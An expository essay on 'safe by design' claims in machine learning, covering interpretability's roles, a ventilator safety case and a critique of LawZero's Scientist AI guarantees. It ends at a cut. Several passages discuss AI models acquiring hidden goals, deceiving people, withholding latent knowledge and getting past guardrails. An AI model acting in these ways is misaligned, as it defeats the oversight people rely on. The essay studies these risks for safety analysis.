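# Safe-by-design claims in machine learning: what interpretability can guarantee and what evidence supports them

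## What "safe by design" means and how interpretability became part of it

Calling a system safe by design means claiming that it is safe because of how its makers built it, not only because it passed tests or because someone watches it in use. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, traces the idea to Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI, who set it out in 1978. Chemical engineers have since tried to remove dangerous materials from their processes rather than accept the danger and build equipment to manage it. Researchers in nanotechnology and in synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, later adopted the phrase "Safe-by-Design".

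The phrase is now common in artificial intelligence too. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, uses it to describe the systems it wants to build. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Casper and Mindermann (2026) expect people to adopt AI with confidence when it is "trustworthy, reliable and secure by design".

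A machine learning model learns its decision rule from examples instead of having developers write it, and the rule can be too complicated for anyone to follow. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. Developers who call a system safe by design often add that people can see how it works, as if that made it safe. The argument linking interpretability to safety dates from 2016 and starts from definitions that engineers had already settled for bridges and chemical plants.

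### Hazard, harm, risk and uncertainty

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international technical standards, defines the usual terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on a society's values at the time. A safe product therefore still carries some risk. ISO/IEC warns that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, when it means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. It advises avoiding the word where a plainer one will do, such as by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

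The word "recognised" is important here. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, distinguishes decisions under risk, such as a roulette bet where the gambler knows the odds, from decisions under uncertainty, such as a choice between two dinner parties where the guest doesn't. In Hansson's view, most engineering decisions are made under uncertainty, even when engineers describe their problems as if the odds were known. For example, some drivers respond to better brakes by driving faster or braking later, and a brake designer cannot meaningfully assign probabilities to such reactions in advance. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of our ignorance that more knowledge could in principle remove, though that knowledge may be impractical to get.

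The Stockholm thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006), by the philosopher Niklas Möller, made epistemic uncertainty part of the concept of safety. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) took their definition from Möller and colleagues: safety is the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty, for outcomes severe enough to count as harms. They count medical treatment, parole and surgical robots as safety matters, but not a spam filter that loses an important email, because any serious consequence is delayed and hypothetical. Including uncertainty has a larger effect than the severity condition. The ISO/IEC wording allows a product to count as safe while it contains a hazard that nobody has recognised, whereas under Möller's definition the uncertainty already makes the product less safe. Interpretability can therefore improve safety by helping people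 discover unrecognised hazards.

Ordinary machine learning deals with risk and leaves most of the uncertainty alone. A model *h* takes features *X*, such as an applicant's income, and predicts a label *Y*, such as repayment. A loss function *L* measures how far the prediction is from the truth, and the model's risk is its expected loss:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Nobody knows the true distribution of *X* and *Y*, so developers minimise the average loss over *m* training examples instead:

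R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why a low value of this average does not ensure safety. The examples may come from a different population than the people the model will be used on. Even when the population is right, some combinations of features hardly occur in the data. They describe an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled no one else in the records. A prediction for such a person depends entirely on assumptions built into the form of the model. Averages also hold over the long run, but a hospital may apply a model to a handful of patients and do much worse than the average on them. Finally, *L* measures an abstract distance between two values rather than injury.

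### Four strategies and an airship

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety-engineering literature and sorted them into four strategies. The table pairs an engineering example of each strategy with the counterpart that Varshney and Alemzadeh proposed for machine learning.

| Strategy | In engineering | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
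| Inherently safe design: leave the hazard out | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can read; features that are causally related to the outcome |
| Safety reserves: build in more than the expected load requires | A bridge able to bear twice its maximum load | Training that limits the worst case across uncertain conditions |
| Safe fail: stay safe when normal operation fails | A handle that stops the train if the driver lets go | A "reject option": the model withholds its prediction and a person decides |
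| Procedural safeguards: measures outside the core system | Audits, training, posted warnings | Software that guides and warns the people who set models up; open code and open data |

In May 1937 the hydrogen-filled airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey, and 36 people died. A designer could make such a fire less likely through inherently safe design, by leaving out the hydrogen, or could keep the hydrogen and add apparatus to stop it from igniting. With the apparatus, the hazard is still on board, and everyone's safety depends on the apparatus working each time, in conditions its designer may not have imagined. ISO/IEC ranks inherently safe design above every other measure for this reason. Properties of the product itself tend to last, whereas guards break or people defeat them, and users may ignore instructions.

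Engineers define inherently safe design differently. Hansson limits the term to excluding a hazard, as opposed to enclosing it or otherwise coping with it. The ISO/IEC definition also covers design changes that only reduce a risk, and Hendershot includes shrinking a hazard until its consequences are tolerable. Under these broader definitions, a developer can correctly apply the term to a system in which the hazard remains. The airship example depends on the narrower sense, removing the hazard instead of controlling it, and that is the sense used here.

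Hendershot adds that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. A "safe by design" claim is therefore incomplete unless it names the hazard. Early refrigerators, for example, ran on ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, or on sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons, which eliminated the danger of fire and poisoning in the kitchen. Decades later the same chemicals turned out to damage the environment, and countries began to phase them out.

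Removing one hazard also doesn't justify dropping the other strategies. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and a calculation showing that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

### How interpretability entered the argument

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied the four strategies to learned models. He argued that the hazard lies in the training data, which may contain patterns that help to predict the outcome there but will not hold where the model is used. Training for accuracy does not favor discarding these patterns. Deep neural networks, large collections of decision trees and other complex models readily absorb them, and their complexity makes it very hard to foresee what they will do once conditions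 change.

Varshney proposes two ways of keeping such patterns out. Developers can insist on models that people can interpret, so that someone can find and exclude features that capture quirks of the data. They can also leave out features that do not cause the outcome, which makes accidental associations less likely to get in. Either way, the pattern is absent from the finished model, as hydrogen is absent from the airship, and nobody has to predict when it would have done damage. Minimising average loss does not produce such a model by itself, so developers have to impose interpretability or causality as an extra constraint, and the model may then score lower on data that resemble the training data. Varshney accepts the lower score, arguing that the constraint reduces epistemic uncertainty and so increases safety, but does not measure the reduction.

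Varshney and Alemzadeh report a case from IBM, where Varshney worked. A team wanted to predict from personnel and pay records which employees would resign within six months. It insisted on an interpretable model and used C5.0, a program that learns decision trees and can write them out as rules. When the team read the rules, it found features that reflected an acquisition. Employees of a company that IBM had bought were under contract to stay for a fixed period. These features predicted well in the historical records but would have misled IBM later.

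This is a convincing illustration of how the method can succeed, but it is a single case told by people involved in the work, and no second team used an opaque model and ordinary data checks for comparison. The case also weakens the comparison with the airship. An airship without hydrogen is free of that hazard whoever flies it. Interpretability makes it possible to remove a quirk the model has learned, but the quirk stays until someone reads the model, knows enough about the company's acquisitions to find the rule odd, and takes it out.

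Dropping a feature may not remove the hazard either. Varshney and Alemzadeh also worked on approving solar panel loans for the rural poor in India. The application forms included surnames, which in that region strongly indicate religion and caste. Using the surname raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair. Dropping it did not ensure fairness, because other features may be correlated with it, so they turned to a safety reserve, a margin on the model's accuracy for each group. When they wrote, they knew of no self-driving car that used interpretable models as an inherently safe design.

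Their paper adds a caveat missing from Varshney's earlier one. Developers often train an opaque model and then use a separate method to explain its behaviour. Varshney and Alemzadeh grant that such post-hoc explanations are appealing for other reasons, but deny that they amount to inherently safe design, because the explanation "is not the decision rule that is actually used". If IBM had trained a neural network, and a post-hoc explanation had listed salary and time since promotion but left out the contract terms, a manager would have approved the explanation while the network went on using the contract terms, and correcting the explanation would not have changed the network.

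Post-hoc explanations can still be useful despite this caveat. One may lead a developer to a fault, which the developer can then confirm in the model itself and repair. Used this way, an explanation belongs with inspection and testing. Casper and Mindermann sort current research similarly, separating the design of a system from verification that it meets its specification. Under design they list training methods and ways of building systems with guarantees, meaning statements proved for every case within stated assumptions. They list interpretability techniques under verification, with formal proofs and robustness tests. Under that classification, a developer who cites interpretability research is offering evidence about a system that already exists. To support a safe-by-design claim, the developer would also have to point to something in how the system was built, for instance that people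 can read the whole model.

### Safe-by-Design in nanotechnology and synthetic biology

Other fields had meanwhile worked out what they could expect from the phrase. For nanomaterials, it mainly meant early testing. *Safe by Design for Nanomaterials* (2021) describes evaluating a material's possible toxicity alongside its chemical function and commercial uses, rather than after products reach the market. Researchers took drug development as a model because drug companies run many safety tests early to find failures early. Yet van de Poel and Robaey (2017) note in *Safe-by-Design* that companies had withdrawn 578 drugs from the market for safety reasons despite this testing.

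In synthetic biology, "safe by design" referred to safeguards built into the organism. Some organisms have a kill switch that stops the cell from functioning. Others need a particular substance to survive, so they are likely to die if they escape. An estimated one cell in a million escapes these safeguards, and a mutation can disable them. Van de Poel and Robaey point out that synthetic biologists call this "inherent safety", although in safety engineering that term meant eliminating the hazard. A kill switch only controls the hazard, like equipment that keeps hydrogen from igniting.

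They also distinguish three meanings of Safe-by-Design: assessing risks during the design phase, managing risks by building safety in, and achieving absolute safety. They consider the second meaning useful and adopt it, but reject the third as unattainable. The distinction also applies to AI, where a developer may use the phrase to describe a way of working and a customer may understand it as a promise about the outcome.

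Their main objection is that a technology's safety depends partly on what users and operators do with it, which designers cannot settle beforehand. Van de Poel and Robaey think it is often a mistake to respond with "idiot-proof" design, a common approach that tries to make users' behaviour irrelevant. Users are among the first to notice an unexpected hazard, and they can improvise. A design that leaves them no room to improvise may protect better against the dangers its designers foresaw but worse against others. It also denies users any say in technologies that shape their lives, which van de Poel and Robaey consider undemocratic. They recommend designing for the responsibility for safety, which means asking who is best placed to deal with each safety issue and building the technology so that this person can do so.

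Robaey had earlier argued, in work on genetically modified seeds, that responsibility can pass to a new owner only if the owner has "epistemic access" to the technology, so that it does not remain a black box and the owner can change and manage it. This supports interpretability independently of Varshney's argument, and for a different reader. Varshney is concerned with a developer looking for quirks before release, while Robaey is concerned with an owner managing the technology afterwards. A set of rules that helps a developer may be useless to a nurse, so evidence that developers found a fault by reading a model does not show that its users will prevent harm by reading it.

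Van de Poel and Robaey argue for shared responsibility on philosophical grounds and offer no trial in which better-informed users prevented more accidents. They also accept that it may be right to deny users some freedom where someone could turn a technology into a weapon, as with engineered viruses. Engineers have not ignored users altogether, since ISO/IEC tells designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* (van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues, 2021), which compares practice across eight engineering faculties in Delft, treats deliberate attack as a matter of security and unintended harm as a matter of safety. A public chatbot raises both concerns, and a design that prevents accidents may give no protection against attackers.

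### Three things called transparency

Developers, regulators and journalists use "transparency" to mean a readable model, an explanation of an output, or disclosure about a system. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, complain that people in the field use this and related terms loosely or interchangeably, which makes progress hard to measure. A bank can provide any one of the three without the others. If it scores applicants by adding up points from a short table, it has a readable model, even if it keeps the table secret. If it tells a refused applicant that their income was too low, it has explained an output, truthfully or not. If it publishes its code, training data or test results, it has disclosed something about the system.

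Publishing a model's code and data does not make the model understandable. Varshney and Alemzadeh class open code and open data as procedural safeguards, separately from interpretable models, and note that an auditor cannot learn enough from code alone because a learned system's behaviour also depends on its data. Rudner and Toner think "black box" is the wrong name for a neural network because researchers understand the mathematics and anyone with access can look at the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But people lack a way to connect millions or billions of these numbers to concepts they care about, such as why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

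Direct interpretability, one of three basic kinds, means that a person can read the model's actual decision rule, as with a short decision tree or a scoring table. Rudner and Toner give the example of a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling by multiplying each by a number. Anyone who knows the numbers can see how much an extra year of either adds to the prediction. In 2021 they judged that using simpler models like this whenever possible might be the best option available.

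Post-hoc explanations come from a separate method applied after training. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to a classification. In a photograph of a German Shepherd, it may highlight the large muzzle. One such map suggested that a network recognised a sailboat partly by the sea around it. But saliency maps do not help an observer see what would have led to a different answer.

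Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations inside a trained neural network. Casper and Mindermann write that its techniques can in some cases suggest what a system internally treats as true, which would help researchers tell a mistaken statement from a dishonest one. Although this research examines the network itself, it still produces a researcher's description of the network, and Varshney and Alemzadeh's caveat applies to that description as much as to a saliency map. The description's value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the network computes.

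## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Suppose a company offers a hospital a program that advises when to take patients off a ventilator, and describes it as "safe by design, because doctors can see how it works". The company hasn't said which danger the design addresses or how often the program may still go wrong, so no result from a ward could contradict the description. Before looking at any evidence, the hospital can ask the company to rewrite the slogan as a testable claim with six parts.

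1. Name the whole system. Staff act on what a screen shows them, and other software may block or change the model's output, so a claim about the model alone tells the hospital little about the ward.
2. Name the hazard. If doctors take the breathing tube out too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they leave it in too long, the patient may get pneumonia. A more cautious setting makes early removal rarer and pneumonia likelier, so the company has to make a separate claim about each.
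3. Name the users and the setting. An experienced consultant may spot bad advice that a junior doctor on a night shift would follow, and the hospital's patients may differ from those whose records trained the model.
4. State the strength. "Never" calls for a proof that covers every case. "Less than once in 10,000 uses" calls for a proved limit or a great deal of data, since a run of clean tests rules out only the higher error rates. "Less often than doctors working alone" calls for a comparison with doctors working alone.
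5. List the assumptions, for instance that the monitors record correctly. A proof holds only where its assumptions do, so each of them needs evidence of its own.
6. Say in advance which result would refute the claim.

The slogan might then become a claim about adult patients in this intensive-care unit: no more of them need the breathing tube back within 48 hours when consultants use the software than when consultants decide alone. The claim assumes that the monitors record correctly and that the patients resemble those in the training data. A trial in which more patients needed the tube back with the software would refute the claim.

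The rewritten claim no longer mentions that doctors can see how the software works. If the company thinks it matters that they can, it has to say what this accomplishes.

### Four jobs for interpretability

A developer may give interpretability any of four jobs, and evidence that it does one of them well is rarely evidence about the others.

Interpretability may help remove a hazard, as when the IBM team read its decision tree and took out features that reflected an acquisition. The evidence for this is in the model. The developer has to show that the model runs the same rule that people read, that someone who knew the subject looked for the hazard, and that other features don't reintroduce it.

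Interpretability may support checks before release. An inspector uses an explanation to decide whether the model is fit for use, but the hazard may still be there. If the explanation is post-hoc, the developer needs evidence that it is faithful to the model. The developer also needs evidence that inspectors can use the explanation to find faults. To test this, researchers can plant known faults in some models and count how many of them inspectors find with and without the explanation.

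Interpretability may help people catch errors in use. For example, a doctor sees an explanation beside each piece of advice and is supposed to notice when the advice is wrong. A faithful explanation is not enough, because the doctor may ignore it or find it so persuasive that over-reliance gets worse. Testing this claim requires an experiment with the kind of people who will use the system. Researchers give some of them advice with explanations and others only the advice, then compare how often each group follows bad advice and rejects good advice.

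Finally, interpretability may help investigators assign responsibility after an accident. They need records from the time of the decision, the exact version of the model, and an explanation that is faithful for that case. A good test is whether independent investigators with the same records reach the same conclusion. Because this use comes too late to prevent the accident under investigation, a developer who cites it as a safety measure also has to show that the resulting blame or repairs prevent later accidents.

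### Where explanations enter a safety case

In healthcare and many other fields, engineers finish their safety work by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents part of a safety case for a model that predicts when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator.

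The argument is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the model meets its safety requirement, "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Extubation is the removal of the breathing tube. The claims below it cover the data, the choice of algorithm, the training and the final checks. Each rests on narrower claims or on a piece of evidence, and a diamond marks any branch that still needs work. A reviewer who doubts one piece of evidence can follow the branch upwards to see which claims depend on it.

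Jia and colleagues hold that developers should prefer a directly interpretable model if it performs about as well as an opaque one. They compared six types of model on intensive-care records by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient from one group above a random patient from the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. Because the interpretable models didn't perform about as well, they chose the network and used post-hoc explanations at three points in the argument.

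During training, the team had to decide whether to include patients whose extubation had failed, meaning that doctors had to put the tube back within 48 hours. Some of these patients may have lost the tube too early, and a model that learned from them might repeat the mistake. The team trained one network with these patients and one without. It then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The right answer was to continue ventilation, and only the network trained without the failed cases gave it. To find out why, the team estimated the influence of each training example *z* on the error for this test patient:

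influence(z) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

*L* is the loss, ∇*L* is its slope with respect to the network's parameters, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that slope changes. The result approximates how much the error would grow if *z* counted slightly more in training, so the team doesn't have to retrain the network once for every example. Among the most influential examples from patients with failed extubations, more made the prediction worse than made it better, and the team left these patients out. This is thin support for the decision, since the analysis concerns a single test patient and only three of the 15 most harmful examples came from failed extubations.

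The team used explanations again in the final checks, as evidence that the network relies on medically sensible factors. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each artificial neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input and credits the difference to the input features. Across the whole dataset, the most important features were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. These results agreed with a published weaning checklist and with the clinicians the team consulted. Such a ranking could expose a network that relied heavily on ethnicity, but it does not show how the network combines the features. Two networks with the same ranking could give different advice about the same patient.

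The last set of explanations supports a claim about robustness. A counterfactual is an altered version of a patient's record that would change the prediction. For a 78-year-old woman predicted to need continued ventilation, the program DiCE produced three counterfactuals. Each changed at least five features, including a change to a successful trial of spontaneous breathing. The team took these results as a sign that a small error in one reading would not change the prediction. But DiCE does not search exhaustively, so it may have missed a smaller change that would. The team adds that one patient cannot establish robustness, and marks the branch as unfinished.

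Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable for assuring safety but insufficient. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure an explanation's quality, and published evaluations conflict about which methods are reliable. Jia and colleagues also accept the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful one could replace the model. Even a faithful explanation only describes what a model does, so a clinician still has to judge whether the model should do it.

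Much of the tree also needs evidence that explanations cannot supply, such as sound data, correct software and measured performance. The team expects that a hospital would often need clinical trials as well. In this safety case, explanations serve to check the model before release. The team suggests that clinicians could also use counterfactuals at the bedside, but nobody had yet used the model on patients, and the paper reports no test of whether clinicians catch more errors with them.

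### LawZero's claim for Scientist AI

LawZero, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes a far more ambitious claim. It writes on its website that its planned system, Scientist AI, has no hidden goals, "eliminating the risks caused by misalignment". Misalignment means that an AI system steers towards outcomes its developers and users did not intend. LawZero adds that "by providing fully interpretable and auditable predictions", Scientist AI "offers the strong safety guarantees" needed to prevent catastrophe. Taken literally, this means that misalignment will never cause harm, and that readable predictions guarantee this.

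Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the technical case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, and it differs on both points. They prove an upper limit on a probability, and the proof does not depend on anyone reading the predictions. LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is also more carefully worded than the website. It describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

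Bengio and colleagues are concerned about how developers train current language models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which expresses human drives such as self-preservation, and then receives rewards for answers that people approve of. They think both stages can give a model goals that nobody specified, and that it may deceive people to achieve those goals.

Their alternative centres on a Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a broad spread of belief over possible explanations of the world and updating on all the training data. They call a Predictor honest if it reports its best approximation of the posterior regardless of what people will do with the answer, so an honest Predictor can still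 be wrong.

Contextualization prepares the data by marking each record as either a fact, such as a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proved theorem, or a communication act, meaning that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, if a Flat Earth Society page stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the record shows only that the society said so. To explain the record, the Predictor also has to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Users can then ask about the Earth itself, whereas an imitator might answer as a member of the society would. Similarly, a plea not to die is evidence about the person who made it, and the Predictor learns to explain the plea instead of continuing in the same voice.

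In consequence-invariant training, nothing rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens after people receive its answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that even rewarding accurate forecasts would be dangerous, because the system might lie to obtain more computing power, or kill everyone to make the world easier to predict. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past data. It may predict the effects of its own answers, but developers must not use those effects to adjust it, or even to choose between two saved versions.

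The formal version of this condition uses symmetry. Take any relabelling σ of future events that leaves the past and the initial probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. If ν is the probability that a training step leads from one Predictor to the next, training has to treat a Predictor *Q* and its relabelled twin σ*Q* alike:

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

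Training that favoured Predictors for bringing about heads would break this equation. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves left or right along a line, with odds influenced by the Predictor's forecasts. A Predictor with mirror symmetry cannot steer the marker to a spot five steps to the right, because it would have to pull equally towards the spot five steps to the left. It could still steer the marker to the centre, which stays in place when the line is mirrored. The condition therefore excludes only some kinds of steering. It applies to the training process, since a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors anyway, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to verify from behaviour.

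The guardrail uses ordinary code to decide whether to release an answer. The code queries the same Predictor for the probability of a certain harm *H*, which designers describe in words, both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts the two probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, and a guardrail with α set at 0.5 would block the answer. Because the guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates, it fails if the Predictor keeps underestimating harm.

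### The bound

The theorem limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of *H* over the whole deployment by more than a limit that the designers set. They sort all possible Predictors into bands of similar training loss, which here measures the distance from the honest posterior. At every step *t* of training,

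P(the Predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training, some fraction of the randomly initialised Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band.

The proof is short. Before training, the dangerous fraction in every band is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad. After training, the dangerous fraction is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band and in any mixture of bands, however training moves Predictors between bands.

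How much the theorem guarantees depends on C_bad. In an invented example where R_shell is one in a billion, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million if C_bad is 1,000, and at most one in ten if C_bad is 100 million. If C_bad is above a billion, the limit exceeds 1 and excludes nothing. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. The safety case therefore depends on their informal arguments that both are small.

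For R_shell, they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 healthy users, which can happen only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this calculation as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem.

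The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, because errors in a single network tend to occur together. A network that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation may fail to recognise it in every conversation, so that one misconception produces all 10,000 errors. According to the paper's appendix, the estimate of rarity can similarly break down if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss.

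Another difficulty with relying on random networks is that the harmlessness of typical ones may not extend to the rare ones that predict well. Bengio said in the 80,000 Hours interview that not much evil could come from a randomly initialised network. A typical random network is harmless because it is incapable, and its loss is high. But R_shell also covers the low-loss bands, which contain only the very rare random networks that happen to predict well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they need dangerous Predictors to be rare in these bands too. They offer a structural argument for this but have not established it for any specific harm.

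Their argument about C_bad is more persuasive, though incomplete. Training that has no signal about later harm can favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happens to correlate with something the training procedure responds to, such as the steepness of the loss. The strength of such correlations in a real network has to be measured, and nobody has done so for this system.

### What the theorem covers

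The six parts of a claim show how far the website and the paper differ.

| Part of the claim | LawZero's website | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | Scientist AI | A single Predictor, trained from scratch, with its guardrail |
| Hazard | Misalignment and "the catastrophic risks of AI" | Harms that require coordinated underestimates of danger |
| Users and setting | None given | Settings where withholding an answer is the cautious choice |
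| Strength | Elimination of the risk | A probability of at most C_bad × R_shell |
| Assumptions | None given | Limited effect of training on the dangerous fraction; neutral data and starting beliefs; an adequate guardrail |
| Refuting result | None given | Many dangerous Predictors within a narrow loss band |

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a Predictor might rate a toxic dose of a drug as safe because every study missed the effect. That Predictor might not count as dangerous, since the definition measures harm by the honest posterior's estimate rather than by what happens to patients. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse, hostile queries, interactions between several Predictors, and the safety of agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. Many customers want agents, which are AI systems that take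 actions of their own.

The assumption about the guardrail is also substantial, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time and small increases in risk can add up. If a hundred answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1, and these increases added together, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%. The authors say that even with a perfect Predictor, anyone who deploys the system must check or assume that this doesn't happen. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore places Scientist AI within a larger arrangement that includes independent verification and operational controls.

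Much of the system also remains to be built. The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it reports no trained Predictor. It does not show that a Predictor trained this way would match the abilities of current language models. It leaves to later work how to approximate the posterior efficiently and how to divide a total risk budget among individual answers.

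Because of cost, the theorem may not cover LawZero's first products. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees require training a model from scratch, which is expensive, and do not hold if developers fine-tune an existing model (continue its training on new data). Yet LawZero plans to make a fine-tuned guardrail as one of its first products. Bengio called an early version "scrappy" and said the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to it, though he expected it to be fine. A customer offered that version should therefore ask for test results rather than rely on the theorem.

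### How small a part interpretability plays

Scientist AI has a readable component, the Explainer, which proposes plain-language statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over several sets of statements to reach its answer. It can then show the statements to the user. But the Predictor can also answer without them, and in either case the probabilities come from a neural network whose computations the method does not make readable. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device". Neither C_bad nor R_shell refers to it, and the proof does not depend on anyone reading the explanations.

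The explanations matter more in the reply to the objection that a network may hold knowledge its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of getting at this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues answer that the stated steps feed into the final probability and that training penalises steps which don't fit together, so a made-up rationale reduces accuracy. They concede that the network could still contain beliefs that it never puts into words. Bengio argued in a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. A system that may withhold knowledge is not "fully interpretable" in the ordinary sense.

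The description better fits the code around the Predictor. The design requires explicit, audited criteria for every decision about what to release, so people could inspect that code directly. The Explainer's statements might also help inspectors before release or users afterwards, but the paper contains no experiment with either group.

### Tests and objections

Bengio and colleagues propose trying to refute their claim by training many Predictors from different random starting points, grouping them into narrow bands by loss, and searching each band for dangerous ones. If researchers found many, R_shell could not be small. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, because if one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, researchers would have to examine about a billion to expect a single example. They could investigate C_bad by checking whether features of the training process, such as gradient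 size, predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. They could test contextualization by comparing answers about a claim with answers about someone making that claim, and checking whether the answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero also plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune larger models and track whether deception falls as the fine-tuning continues. LawZero has already had trouble measuring ability, because in its experiments most openly available models did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio takes this as a sign that their developers had trained them specifically to do well on those benchmarks.

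Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that people could easily turn the Predictor into an agent by asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying it out. Bengio replied that this is part of the plan. The same network would propose actions and estimate their harm, and training would keep it from exploiting questions on which its harm estimates are uncertain. He expects similar mathematics to apply to this version, but the 2026 paper does not cover such agents.

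Using the Predictor as a guardrail on another company's agent raises a different problem, because a more capable agent might find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Bengio conceded that the completely adversarial case is "hopeless", since no guardrail is perfect. His partial answers are that the guardrail can reject any question for which its confidence in its own estimate is low, and that predicting harm is a narrower task which may need less computing power.

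Others doubt that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. A commenter on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 version of the proposal, argues that a strong enough system would form hypotheses about itself. Something equivalent to goals could then arise wherever its picture of the world doesn't match reality. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another LessWrong post, predicts the same alignment failures as in agentic AI. The 2026 paper answers that the origin of a hidden goal doesn't matter, because to do harm the Predictor would still have to give coordinated false estimates, which are rare in every band. The strength of this answer depends on the argument that R_shell is small.

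Wiblin also asked whether a system that cannot act or experiment would be less capable. Bengio expects it to be more capable, because Scientist AI would reason in explicit steps and could learn from records of what other agents did. Wiblin responded that, if so, the leading companies would presumably be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their current methods.

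The remaining worry is whether the method works outside mathematics and science, where almost all the data are things people said. Wiblin could imagine it working well in psychology or "completely falling apart". Bengio thinks that if it failed, the Predictor would return probabilities far from 0 and 1, making the guardrail more cautious. This assumes that the Predictor can detect when it doesn't understand a question. Bengio and colleagues list adequate understanding of language among their assumptions and recommend testing it. The guardrail depends heavily on this assumption because most of the harms it must recognise involve people. If the Predictor confidently misread the word "harm", the guardrail would release answers it should withhold.

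## Small models that a person can read in full

The case for interpretability as a safety measure is strongest for directly interpretable models, because a reader who finds a fault in the decision rule can correct the rule itself. The best-known example comes from research on pneumonia. Nobody can correct the network inside Scientist AI in this way.

### The asthma rule

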